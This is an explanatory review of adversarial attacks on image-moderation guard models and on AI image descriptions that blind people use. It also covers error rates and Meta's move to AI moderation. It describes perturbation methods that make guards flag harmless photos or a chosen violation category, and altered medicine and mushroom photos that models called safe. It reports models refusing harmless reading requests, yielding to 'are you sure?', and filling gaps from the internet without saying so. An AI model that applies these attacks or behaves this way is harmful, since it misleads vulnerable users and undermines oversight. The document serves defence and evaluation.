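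Google's ShieldGemma 2 reviews images without a conversation. It takes a picture and one written rule, and returns a score for whether the picture breaks the rule. In *ShieldGemma 2*, Google's ShieldGemma Team (2025) says it trained the model on "adversarial" images, which here means borderline pictures generated from descriptions that an earlier guard had misjudged. Training on these may help with difficult cases, but it isn't evidence that the model resists perturbations.

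The Google results also show that a score depends heavily on the test images. For sexually explicit content, the model's F1 score was 0.89 on pictures that Google had generated, but 0.64 on an outside collection of real and generated pictures. Google had relabelled the outside collection under its own rules, and far fewer of the images then counted as harmful. A platform therefore can't assume that the labels in a public test set fit its own rules, because a picture that breaks one company's rules may be acceptable under another's. The ShieldGemma Team also excludes pictures that are harmful only because of the words written on an innocent image, so many hateful memes would be left out.

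The tests reported for the two guard models from summer 2026 still leave a gap. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Mistral's model, lists 16 benchmarks, three of which involve images. The model's average F1 on those three is 0.84. Singh and colleagues tested Nvidia's model for six things, including speed, languages and false positives, but not for resistance to altered pixels. The model wrongly flagged 3% of harmless exam questions, diagrams and documents. Most of these errors were on documents, which can look like private information. A platform that handles many forms or receipts should test those separately.

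Calvi and colleagues also found that Nvidia's model and Llama Guard 4 did worse on image-only tests, and suggest this is because both treat the material as part of a conversation. Operators who want to screen uploads should check what a guard model was built to do before comparing scores.

Although newer figures are lacking, *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that altered images can still defeat modern AI-based content moderation.

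### Harmless pictures labelled unsafe

In a footnote, Chi and colleagues say that an attacker could also make their model classify a safe conversation as unsafe, but that this "does not seem to be a useful goal". Shi and colleagues, who presented their study at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026, disagree. They imagine a competitor or vandal who wants a service to fail its customers, and so alters ordinary photographs and posts them on public websites. Other people download the photographs and upload them to, say, an image editor, whose guard model then blocks the request as violent or sexual. If this happens often enough, customers stop trusting the service, or its operator turns the filter off.

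The guard judges the picture and the text together, and this attacker, unlike someone hiding harmful material, can't know what text a stranger will write. An older technique tunes the picture against a set of practice requests. It made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless pictures unsafe 96.5% of the time with those requests and 68.7% of the time with new, realistic ones.

Shi and colleagues therefore focused on the picture. A guard's image encoder tends to give violent or sexual pictures similar numbers, whatever text comes with them. The researchers altered each harmless photograph so that its numbers moved closer to those of a varied collection of unsafe images. They used a varied collection because imitating a single image might make the result depend on that image's peculiarities, such as its colours. On the same pictures and new requests, this raised the success rate to 82.8%.

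The test covered four guard models and used 100 everyday photographs sampled from each of two public collections. For each photograph, another AI model wrote ten requests like those a user might make. For a picture of a teal van on a residential street, these included painting the van red, removing the background and guessing the country. The table shows how often each guard model labelled the altered picture unsafe. Each range covers the two collections.

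| Guard model | Budget of 8 steps | Budget of 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% to 80.5% | 82.8% to 84.3% |
| LlavaGuard | 74.0% to 77.5% | 78.7% to 79.2% |
| QwenGuard | 78.4% to 80.6% | 83.2% to 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% to 72.8% | 75.6% to 77.2% |

The paper's headline range of 78% to 84% matches the results for Llama Guard 3 Vision, but the range across all four guards is 70% to 86%. These are probably percentages of all picture-and-request pairs, since 78.4% of 100 pictures isn't a whole number. If so, the same altered picture may fail with one request and pass with another.

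The guards' false alarm rate on the unaltered photographs was at most 0.4%, but the researchers had already removed pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged and replaced any request that caused a false alarm on the clean picture. This selection makes it easier to attribute later alarms to the perturbation, but it also means platforms can't use the rate to estimate how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use.

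The study has no random-noise test, but another of its experiments serves a similar purpose. Shi and colleagues showed each guard the pictures they had altered to mislead the other three. These perturbations were made with the same method, but they caused false alarms only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Each perturbation evidently worked because it suited one particular model, not because the guards reacted to tampering in general.

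The attacker could also choose which violation the model reported. When the researchers used only violent images as the reference collection, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled 80.6% of the harmless pictures as violent crime. When they used images of sex-related crime, it labelled 79.8% as sex-related crime. *LlavaGuard* describes a model that gives a rating, a category and a reason. That model was almost as easy to steer, at about 77% for both violence and sexual content. If a platform bases penalties on the category, an attacker could therefore aim for the one with the harshest penalty.

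Even without any text request, Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 75% of the altered pictures from one collection and 78% from the other, so the result is relevant to photographs posted without a caption. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced the success rate only from 78.4% to 71.2%, so an altered picture could remain effective after a website compresses it.

Shi and colleagues call the altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals, but they tested this with a software measure of visual difference and didn't ask people. Identical images score 0 on this measure, and their pictures scored 0.21 with the smaller budget and 0.31 with the larger one. We can't tell from these scores whether a viewer would see anything odd. Even a viewer who noticed some grain would probably blame a poor camera, and would have no reason to expect the picture to be flagged as violent.

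### What white-box access leaves unknown

In the main tests, the researchers had full access to the internals of the guard model they were attacking. A real attacker could have the same access to the four models, because anyone can download them. But many platforms use private models, and the study didn't test any closed moderation service.

Shi and colleagues designed each perturbation for one model and didn't try to make it work on others, so the low success rate on other guards doesn't show how well an attack designed to transfer would work. They attribute the low rate to differences between the guards' image encoders, which would also hinder an attacker who doesn't know a platform's encoder. They regard poor transfer as an advantage for a competitor using the attack, because the competitor's own filter would be unaffected. Zhang and colleagues did aim for transfer when they misled commercial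 chatbots, but whether a similar approach could cause false alarms in a closed moderation service remains an open question.

A hosted service may also use a model or image encoder that is publicly available. Meta offers Llama Guard 4 through an online moderation service but lets people download the model too. Llama Guard 4 uses the same image encoder as two of Meta's general models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. An attacker could study any of the three on a private computer without sending the service any test images. Before relying on a vendor's claim that its system is private, a buyer should ask which model and image encoder it uses and whether either is publicly available.

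Access to the guard wouldn't show everything a platform does with its output. The four guards in the KDD study returned labels, but a platform may act on scores. A perturbation that raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6 might only send the picture to a reviewer, while one that raises it to 0.99 might get the picture deleted automatically. Shi and colleagues suggest that a service may escalate its enforcement after an alarm, but they didn't test this on a real platform, so their success rates don't measure how often posts are deleted or accounts are suspended.

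### Who causes each failure

Both studies attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision with the same limit of 8 steps. Chi and colleagues reversed at least 62% of its correct labels on harmful requests, while Shi and colleagues reversed about 80% on harmless ones. These results show that developers can't treat false alarms as the safe kind of error and test only for misses. They don't prove that false alarms are easier to cause, because Shi and colleagues used a newer attack and the harmful requests contained words that the attacker couldn't change.

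The person who alters a picture to get harmful content past review is usually the one who sends it. That person knows what the picture shows, can choose the caption, and can try another version if the first one fails. However, the platform can notice repeated failed attempts from one account, and penalizing that account punishes the person responsible.

An attacker can cause a false alarm without an account on the platform, because the person who uploads the altered picture may have found it on a public website and shared it in good faith. If several people share it, they all appear to be breaking the same rule, and any wrongful suspension falls on them. They can't easily defend themselves, because they may get a notice for "violent content" about a picture of a van, with nothing visible in the picture to explain why.

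A human reviewer would normally recognise the van immediately, and would also recognise most harmful pictures that a perturbation had hidden from the guard. But a reviewer sees the van only if the platform checks alarms before acting on them or the user appeals. A reviewer sees the hidden harmful picture only if a user reports it or a random check picks it up.

A platform can test its content review by running altered pictures through the whole process from test accounts. It can test for missed harm with pictures its reviewers have already removed, but it needs ordinary uploads, including documents and pictures without captions, to test for false alarms. It should record the category, the score and the final action for each picture, because a wrong label that leads to a quick human check does much less damage than one that closes an account.

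## Testing image descriptions that blind people rely on

Blind people usually can't compare a model's description with the picture, so they may not notice an obviously wrong description or a change to the image that any sighted person would see. Errors are common even when nobody has tampered with the picture. In a two-week study of 20 blind and low-vision people, about one question in five got an answer that was at least partly false.

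### Alt text, phone apps and smart glasses

Many blind people use a screen reader, software that reads the contents of a screen aloud. When it reaches an image on a web page, it reads the alt text, a written description that comes with the image. If the page's author hasn't written one, a VLM can. Google's screen reader, TalkBack, uses a Gemini model, according to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025).

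Phone apps such as Be My AI (the AI feature of Be My Eyes), Microsoft's Seeing AI and Envision describe photographs and answer follow-up questions. Smart glasses such as Meta's Ray-Bans can do similar work hands-free. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises a trial in which 13 blind and low-vision people tried six set scenarios and succeeded in 63 of 78 attempts, so about one in five failed. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), 9 of 15 participants welcomed hands-free devices but cared more about how good the AI was than what they had to wear.

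Published alt text needs particular care because a mistake reaches every blind visitor, who usually can't ask a follow-up question. *CANVAS* (2026), a study of 150 AI descriptions of artworks, found that no model expressed uncertainty in more than 10% of its descriptions. It recommends that a sighted person check each description against the image before publication.

### Errors on ordinary photographs

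The most detailed recent evidence comes from Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build an app that works like Seeing AI, and gave it to 13 blind and 7 low-vision people in late 2024. Participants took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description, could ask questions, and rated the result. The researchers then checked the descriptions and answers against the photographs in 551 diary entries.

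About two-thirds of the app's use was at home. Participants most often used it to identify something or to read text, numbers or graphics. One participant checked from a treadmill that her guide dog was still nearby, and another looked for earphones he had dropped outdoors. A sculptor used the app to find out how sighted people might interpret his clay pieces.

The first descriptions had no errors in 91.8% of cases, though each was only one sentence long and so had few chances to be wrong. Participants asked at least one question in 68% of entries, and the answers were much less reliable. The table covers the 549 questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photograph.

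| Result | All questions (549) | Requests to read text or graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but without errors | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| The model declined to answer | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| The model ignored the question, or the connection failed | 4.0% | 6.4% |

These percentages include questions that got no answer. Of the answers the app gave, 26% contained something false, rising to 46% for text and graphics. The wording gave listeners no sign of the mistakes, which were often small and plausible, such as a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg, a wrong cooking time or a wrong address.

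The model mostly refused requests because it treated the content as sensitive, so its refusals did not show which tasks were beyond its ability. It was also inconsistent, refusing to read some letters but reading out another in full, including details of the recipient's salary. When text was too blurred to read, it tended to give a confident answer anyway.

Participants nevertheless rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings typically came from people who had found out that an answer was wrong. When one participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould, the app answered no, but a friend who was present could see the mould. Without the friend, the participant might have rated that answer highly. Developers therefore can't use blind users' satisfaction scores instead of having someone compare the answers with the pictures.

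GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones probably read labels better. A participant in Chen and colleagues' study said that Be My AI had been "really bad at numbers in the beginning" but had since improved. The 20 participants in the diary study were also experienced users, who may know better than beginners how to photograph an object and phrase a question. An operator who wants a current error rate must repeat the exercise with the current model, using photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Such photographs are often blurred, badly cropped or the wrong way up, problems that a test on stock pictures would miss.

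### How people check an answer

Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, interviewed six people about when they trust these tools. One said she would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. Another scans the barcode on a can, then asks the AI what it is and checks whether the answers match. Others take three or four photographs from different angles, or give up on the AI and phone a human volunteer when the question concerns money or a document.

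The barcode is a strong check because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the picture, although it can't show the expiry date or whether someone has refilled the container. Taking several photographs can expose a mistake caused by glare or a bad angle, but a model that confuses two similar bottles may do so every time. Asking "are you sure?" is a weaker check still. When one participant asked this about a red shirt, the model apologised and called it maroon. The change cast doubt on the first answer but didn't show that the second was right, since models tend to agree with whoever is questioning them.

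Participants often blamed themselves for errors, saying that they must have held the camera badly or had poor light. They were probably right sometimes, but they couldn't check the photograph as a sighted user could. A blind user who wrongly accepts the blame has no reason to report the model's error or to distrust the model next time. In a related complaint, a participant in *Sighted by Default* said that an assistant used the internet to fill in what it couldn't see, without saying so.

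Chen and colleagues tested whether comparing several answers helps people find mistakes. Their 15 participants were blind, though some could perceive light. The participants worked with nine images chosen because they are difficult for models. For each image, a participant had up to four minutes to point out unreliable claims in a single description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a summary of where those nine agreed and differed.

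| | One description | List of nine | Summary of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Flags on claims that really were false or speculative | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Flags on claims that were sound | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged more factual claims when they had the summary, and their flags were no less accurate. About a fifth of the claims they flagged in single descriptions were correct, compared with an eighth when they had the summary. Some of the increase in flags may have occurred because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. The study didn't include altered images.

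When people had only one description, 13 of their 24 flags were for a lack of detail. A long, fluent description would probably pass that check even if it were wrong. When people had several descriptions, they relied almost entirely on disagreements between them, which can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

Exploring the image by touch may also help. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites earlier work in which blind participants who moved a finger over a picture to hear what was in each part became more sceptical of the AI's errors than people who only read captions.

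### When nobody is looking at the picture

Attackers normally keep perturbations small so that people won't notice them. If the person relying on the description can't see the image, an attacker can make a stronger change, which is more likely to work. The attacker then only has to worry that a sighted person might also see the picture and warn the user.

How easily an attacker could do this depends on where the picture comes from. When a blind person photographs a tin in the kitchen, nobody else has had a chance to change the pixels, so an attacker would have to tamper with the tin or the phone. But whoever supplies a picture on a web page, in a message or in a shop listing controls every pixel. Such a picture is also much harder to check, because the user can't photograph the object from another angle, feel it or scan its barcode. A second app or a sighted helper may be the only options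 left.

Someone who wanted to deceive a single blind recipient could send a picture of something else, without needing a perturbation. A perturbation is more useful when sighted people see the same image. For instance, a dishonest seller might want a listing to look normal to most customers while a model describes a better product to blind ones. Some sighted customers might notice odd speckling, but they would have little reason to think it mattered.

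Changing a small part of an image can be enough to control the whole description. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) altered 7 of an image's 577 square patches, about 1.2% of it, and made BLIP, an older captioning model, write captions chosen in advance in 94% to 96% of tests. The attack required full access to the model. It limited how many patches changed but not how strongly their pixels changed, so a sighted viewer might well see the changes.

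### Measuring how far a caption moves

Vice and colleagues, whose changes to images' high frequencies shifted verdicts of real or fake, also tried to disrupt captions. They used the same trial-and-error search to look for the changes that made the new caption differ most from the original. They altered a narrow band of middle frequencies, which they expected to affect how a model separates objects from their background.

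To measure the distance, they gave both captions to CLIP, which turned each into a list of numbers. If *a* is the list for the original caption and *b* the list for the new one, then

similarity = ( *a* · *b* ) / ( |*a*| × |*b*| )

drift = 1 − similarity

The top line multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' overall size. Identical captions have a drift of 0. For each image, the search stopped when it reached a drift of 0.5 or had tried 50 candidates. The table shows the averages for Qwen2-VL-7B on eight of the ten image sets.

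| Image set | Average drift | Average change in caption length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generated: fantasy scenes | 0.25 | +1.2 |
| Generated: outdoor scenes | 0.24 | −1.1 |
| Generated: tiny images (CIFAKE) | 0.05 | +0.1 |
| Photographs: Flickr30k | 0.18 | −6.3 |
| Photographs: COCO | 0.15 | −6.4 |
| Photographs: ImageNet | 0.14 | −5.2 |
| Photographs: Google Conceptual Captions | 0.11 | −2.0 |
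| Photographs: tiny images (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 | +0.9 |

Average drift ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across the ten sets, about half the target at most. Captions got shorter on four of the five photograph sets. On three of these they lost five or six tokens, which might be a phrase such as "beside a parked car". Results for individual photographs varied so widely that many captions probably grew longer. Other models didn't consistently write shorter captions either. On COCO, for example, the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B wrote slightly longer ones after the attack.

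Drift is a poor measure of danger because it counts any change of meaning or wording, whether or not the new caption is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the model captioned a generated picture of a robot "Journey Through the Giant's Factory", in Chinese, then described the altered version in much more detail. The second caption had drifted far from the first but was more useful. Changing "take one 6 mg tablet" to "take one 8 mg tablet" would probably produce very little drift, but it could matter more to the user than the rest of the description.

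The experiment also doesn't establish how much of the drift came from choosing middle frequencies. High-frequency changes, which the program had selected for their effect on realism ratings, produced an average drift of 0.13 on photographs, compared with 0.17 for the changes designed to disrupt captions. On generated images the figures were 0.09 and 0.15. Almost any change might therefore cause some drift, and Vice and colleagues report no comparison with random noise in the same band. No blind users took part, so the study can't show whether the new captions would have misled anyone.

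A more informative test would split each caption into separate facts, as ByteDance does with its video descriptions, and count how many became false or disappeared. It would count facts about doses, warnings, names and directions separately from facts about background scenery. The tester could also give the drift score a scale by measuring the drift between two people's captions of the same photograph and between captions of unrelated photographs.

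### A dangerous item described as safe

Zhang and colleagues tested errors with more serious consequences. They altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. They then asked six models whether the pictured medicine was safe to take during pregnancy. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave the correct warning, but the other five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each called it safe all five times they were asked.

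Because the models read the printing on the box, this attack needed to change pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, four times the usual limit of 8. A sighted person would be more likely to notice changes of that size, especially on plain packaging, but a blind user would not see them. Checking with a second model might not help either, since someone who asked two of the six models at random would have had a two-in-three chance of getting the answer "safe" from both.

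The reverse error is also possible. With the same budget, the researchers made a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, resemble Roaccutane, and Grok warned that it could seriously harm the baby. Grok left out the name Roaccutane when asked for a single sentence, but included it when the question allowed a long answer, which would alert a user who expected Tylenol. Blind users often prefer short answers because long ones take time to listen to, but for a medicine they would do better to ask first what is written on the box.

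The food examples involved only Grok. The researchers altered a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom, to resemble an edible oyster mushroom, and imagined it in a social media post recommending foraged mushrooms for soup. Grok endorsed the recommendation when asked about it. They also altered a photograph of a pufferfish, which can contain a deadly poison, to resemble an edible rockfish. Grok recommended cooking it at home and gave a recipe.

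These are single pictures, so they show that the error can happen but not how often. Zhang and colleagues don't report Grok's answers for the unaltered mushroom and fish, and a model might misjudge a death cap even without an attack. The scenario is also a social media post, not a blind person holding a mushroom. That person's own photograph would contain no perturbation, so the danger would come from an ordinary mistake by the model.

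### Errors in tests and harm in daily life

The consequences recorded in the diary study all came from ordinary errors. The app gave one participant the wrong seat number on an aeroplane, which caused confusion during boarding. It gave another the wrong location for a button on a car stereo. A third, who was setting up a printer, recognised that the app had invented braille markings and given inaccurate instructions. The wrong medicine doses are more worrying, but Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues don't report that anyone took the wrong amount.

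Serious harm would have been hard to observe in that study. The researchers had told participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, and a two-week study of 20 people is too small to reveal rare accidents. People are also unlikely to report a mistake they never discover. Neither the diary study nor the six interviews included a check for manipulated pictures, so they can't show whether blind users have already encountered any.

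The experiments with altered images have the opposite gap, because they measured what models wrote but not how blind people used the descriptions. To connect the two, researchers could ask blind participants to choose between products in a mock online shop where some listings have altered pictures, and record which product each person chose, how they checked it and whether they noticed anything wrong. The same participants should also see unaltered listings, since some of their wrong choices would come from the model's everyday errors. Some of the alterations should be easy for sighted people to see, because a test limited to invisible changes would miss attacks that work only on people who can't see them.

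## Working out who is harmed and how often

A platform that reviews millions of images a day makes thousands of mistakes even with an accurate model. The share of its flags that are wrong rises sharply as harmful images become rarer. The damage is also uneven, because a few hundred errors about one person can do serious harm without visibly changing the platform's averages.

### Why most flags can be wrong

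In this invented example, a platform receives 10 million images a day, and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, break its rules. This 0.1% is the base rate. The platform's model catches 95% of the violating images and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990,000.

correct flags = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

false flags = 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900

share of flags that are right = 9,500 / (9,500 + 99,900) ≈ 0.087

The model rarely flags a harmless image, but the platform receives 999 harmless images for every violating one, so only about 9% of the model's flags are correct.

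In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of violating images that the model catches and *f* the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *bh* / [ *bh* + (1 − *b*)*f* ]

The same model gives very different results at different base rates.

| Share of images that break the rules | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
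| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

A guard model tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless images can score very well and still produce mostly false alarms on a real platform, because harmful images are rare there. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If 1 in 1,000 images is harmful, a model that makes the right decision on 99.0% of images is less accurate than a program that approves everything, which is right on 99.9%.

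Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives much better results than 9%, with about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram correct at the end of the first half of 2026. Harmful material is rare there too. Meta estimates that nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter, and violent and graphic content 0.20% to 0.21%. The base rate among new uploads is probably higher, since Meta removes some violating posts before many people see them.

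For 91% of flags to be right in the invented example, the model could wrongly flag only about 940 of the 9.99 million harmless images, or one in 10,600. A platform can get closer to 91% by acting only on very high scores, matching uploads against known violations and asking people about doubtful cases. Spam also raises the share of flags that are right, because it is common and often easy to recognise. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), spam accounted for 10.9 million of the 23.8 million ordinary posts the company removed in the EU in the first half of 2025.

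Even with 91% of removals correct, many people lose posts they were entitled to publish. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and that less than one in every 1,000 posts was removed by mistake. Both rates count the same errors, the first as a share of removals and the second as a share of all posts. Nightingale, a reporter for the news site The Post Millennial, gives Meta's count for that quarter as over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total.

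### How an average hides an attack on one person

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 violating images in the example are copies of one abusive picture, such as a sexual deepfake of a teacher. At first the model misses 5% of the copies, the same share as for other violating images. Then someone alters the copies, and the model misses 70% of them. These figures are also invented, but Chi and colleagues measured a rise from 21% to 70% when they attacked Llama Guard 3 Vision.

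| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the picture that get through, out of 500 | 25 | 350 |
| All violating images that get through, out of 10,000 | 500 | 825 |
| Violating images caught | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Flags that are right | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Fourteen times as many copies of the teacher's picture now get through. These 325 extra mistakes lower overall accuracy by only about 0.003 percentage points, because there are 10 million decisions in total.

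The share of violating images caught does fall noticeably, but the platform can estimate it only by sampling the images that the model passed. If staff check a random 10,000 of the images passed that day, they have about a 30% chance of seeing even one of the 350 copies, so the teacher, or somebody who knows the teacher, will probably find out before the platform does.

Ordinary errors usually affect many unrelated people. An attacker can concentrate errors on a particular person by choosing that person's picture and reusing an alteration that has already worked on it. A miss rate measured on a varied set of images does not measure this risk.

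Counting views instead of images can hide the harm further. ByteDance weights its missed violations by views, which makes sense for a video that millions of people might watch. But a fake nude seen by 300 of the victim's coworkers adds almost nothing to a platform's total views, even though their opinions may matter most to the victim.

Averages across different rules can also hide a high error rate for one of them, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement, so it measures the error rate for each separately before adding up the wrongful removals. If spam made up 95% of removals and 93% of those were correct, 91% of all removals would be correct even if only 60% of the non-spam removals were.

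An error rate averaged over time can hide a short spike in mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled wrongful removals for what it calls a very brief period. Meta says its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent that quarter.

A platform could look for concentrated harm by grouping near-identical copies of each picture and reporting the groups with the highest miss rates. It could also count how many people its errors affected, and how many times each, because one person losing five posts in a month is a different problem from five people losing one each.

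### People shown in sexual deepfakes

The available figures on sexual deepfakes cover the tools more than the victims. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude ones. It also sent legal warnings to 46 companies. The advertisement count doesn't show how many people were harmed, and it would rise if Meta got better at finding these advertisements, even if the number being posted stayed the same.

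Some evidence suggests that platforms leave up sexual material that breaks their rules. Harrison Dupré writes that Futurism found AI-generated videos of the sexual abuse of girls and young women on Meta's platforms, and that Meta failed to remove them even when users reported them. The videos may not show real people, so we can't tell from them how often someone reports a deepfake of themselves and gets no help.

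Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions for users in the EU. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it examined 18 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported for nudity or sexual activity, and disagreed with the platform on 11 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). The sample is small, the cases aren't limited to deepfakes, and people usually bring disputes they think they can win.

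A fake nude can be hard for a model to classify even without any tampering. If a platform bans all nudity, the model only has to recognise a naked body. But if the platform allows adult material, the rule may depend on whether the person agreed to the picture, which the image itself doesn't show. The first removal then depends on the victim finding the picture and reporting it.

Matching can then help remove copies. Meta says in its EU report that it typically removes near-identical copies as well as exact ones. The report's accuracy measure covers only automated removals that Meta later reversed, so it doesn't measure how many altered copies the matching missed.

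### Users banned by mistake

A wrongful ban can harm people who earn their living on a platform much more than a deleted post would. *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts cases that the *New York Times* investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta told Hanson that the accounts had broken its rules on fraud and deception. It rejected her appeal a week later and said she couldn't request another review.

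Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken control of them. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta's staff, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. If the hackers posted prohibited images, the moderation system may have classified the images correctly but attributed them to the wrong person.

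More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Anyone can sign, so the number of signatures is a better measure of public anger than of how many bans were mistaken.

According to Meta's EU figures for the first half of 2025, the company closed 108.7 million Facebook accounts, 97% of them automatically. It received 3.8 million complaints about closures and restored about 862,000 accounts, which is 0.8% of the closures but 23% of the complaints.

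The 0.8% figure probably understates the risk to a real person, because most closures were for "account integrity" and many of those accounts were presumably fakes whose creators had little reason to complain. The 23% figure probably overstates it, because people who complain are more likely than others to have a good case. Meta also says that some restorations relate to complaints from an earlier period and that not every restoration means it made a mistake.

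Meta often reverses even the most serious label on individual posts when users complain. EU users complained about 55,618 Facebook removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse or nudity, and Meta restored 25,689 posts, equivalent to 46% of the complaints. The equivalent figure for hateful conduct was 12%. Posts removed under the child exploitation and nudity label might include parents' bath-time photographs, but Meta doesn't say what the restored posts showed.

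Independent checks cover far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but obtained the relevant content in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. It also disagreed in 52% of the nearly 600 cases it reviewed about removed posts. One of these cases involved a Czech photographer's artistic nude, which Facebook had removed even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored it in March 2026.

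The 35% and 52% figures come from people who chose to dispute a decision and from cases where the platform supplied the material, so they don't measure how often platforms err in general. The centre also doesn't take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so its figures exclude people in Rodney's position.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would give more of its content enforcement to newer AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside companies. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Meta had paid firms such as Accenture to supply human moderators.

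heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, says that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to have AI do 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of 2026. Insiders told the newspaper that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company was moving too quickly and lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

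In November, Meta employees made similar complaints to the *Guardian*. According to Harrison Dupré, they called the change "a mess" and said that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. One employee described trying to contact certain teams and finding that they no longer existed. Others spoke of "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré says that some teams kept two-thirds or half of their staff, but *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the news site bdnews24, says that some lost half or two-thirds.

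The same bdnews24 article reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the 2025 monthly rate. The increase fits the employees' account, but the group may also have received more reports because it had become better known. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes, or whether the new systems made them.

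Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It denied enforcing its rules according to political affiliation, and pointed out that users can appeal. Constantin reports that in July Meta had told the *New York Times* that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, Hanson's and Rodney's cases aren't evidence against the new systems, though they show how much harm a wrongful automated ban can do.

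Other figures from Meta lend some support to its position. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the middle of 2026, the share of removals that were correct rose from more than 87% to about 92% on Instagram and stayed near 91% on Facebook. If the new systems had caused a large increase in wrongful removals by June, these figures should have fallen. They don't cover the period between June and November, and they count pieces of content, not accounts.

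The 13% is hard to interpret without knowing which numbers Meta divided to get it. Suppose human reviewers get 10 of every 100 removals wrong. A 13% improvement would reduce that to 8.7. But AI review is cheap, so a platform may do much more of it, and if removals rise by more than 15%, the total number of wrongful removals goes up despite the lower error rate.

Some categories could also have got worse despite an average improvement of 13%. In March, Meta said that one system had cut mistakes on adult sexual solicitation by more than 60% while finding twice as many violations as its review teams. If the tests are comparable, the other categories must have improved by less than 13% on average.

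People may be the wrong comparison for many posts, because automated tools already made 81% of the ordinary Facebook removals in the EU in early 2025. For most removals, the relevant comparison is between the new AI and the old AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company deploys a system only once it has consistently outperformed existing methods in all its tests, and that it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It also says that people make the final decision on appeals against account bans, which is hard to reconcile with Constantin's account of automated rejections.

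Neither side has published the data that would settle the dispute. The employees gave no counts of wrongful removals and no sample of decisions that an outsider could check. Meta hasn't released its test cases, the error counts behind its percentages, or a comparison of the old and new systems for each language and type of violation. It also hasn't said how the new systems perform on images alone, or on images altered to mislead them. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of removed posts to estimate how many removals were correct, and that the labellers sometimes make mistakes. If outsiders could check a random selection of those labelled posts, with personal details removed, the results would be more convincing than another average.

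### Speakers of poorly served languages

Image posts often have captions or words in the picture, so a model can misjudge a post by misreading the language. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. The company gave no error rates by language with that claim, so the claim doesn't show how accurate the systems are in each language.

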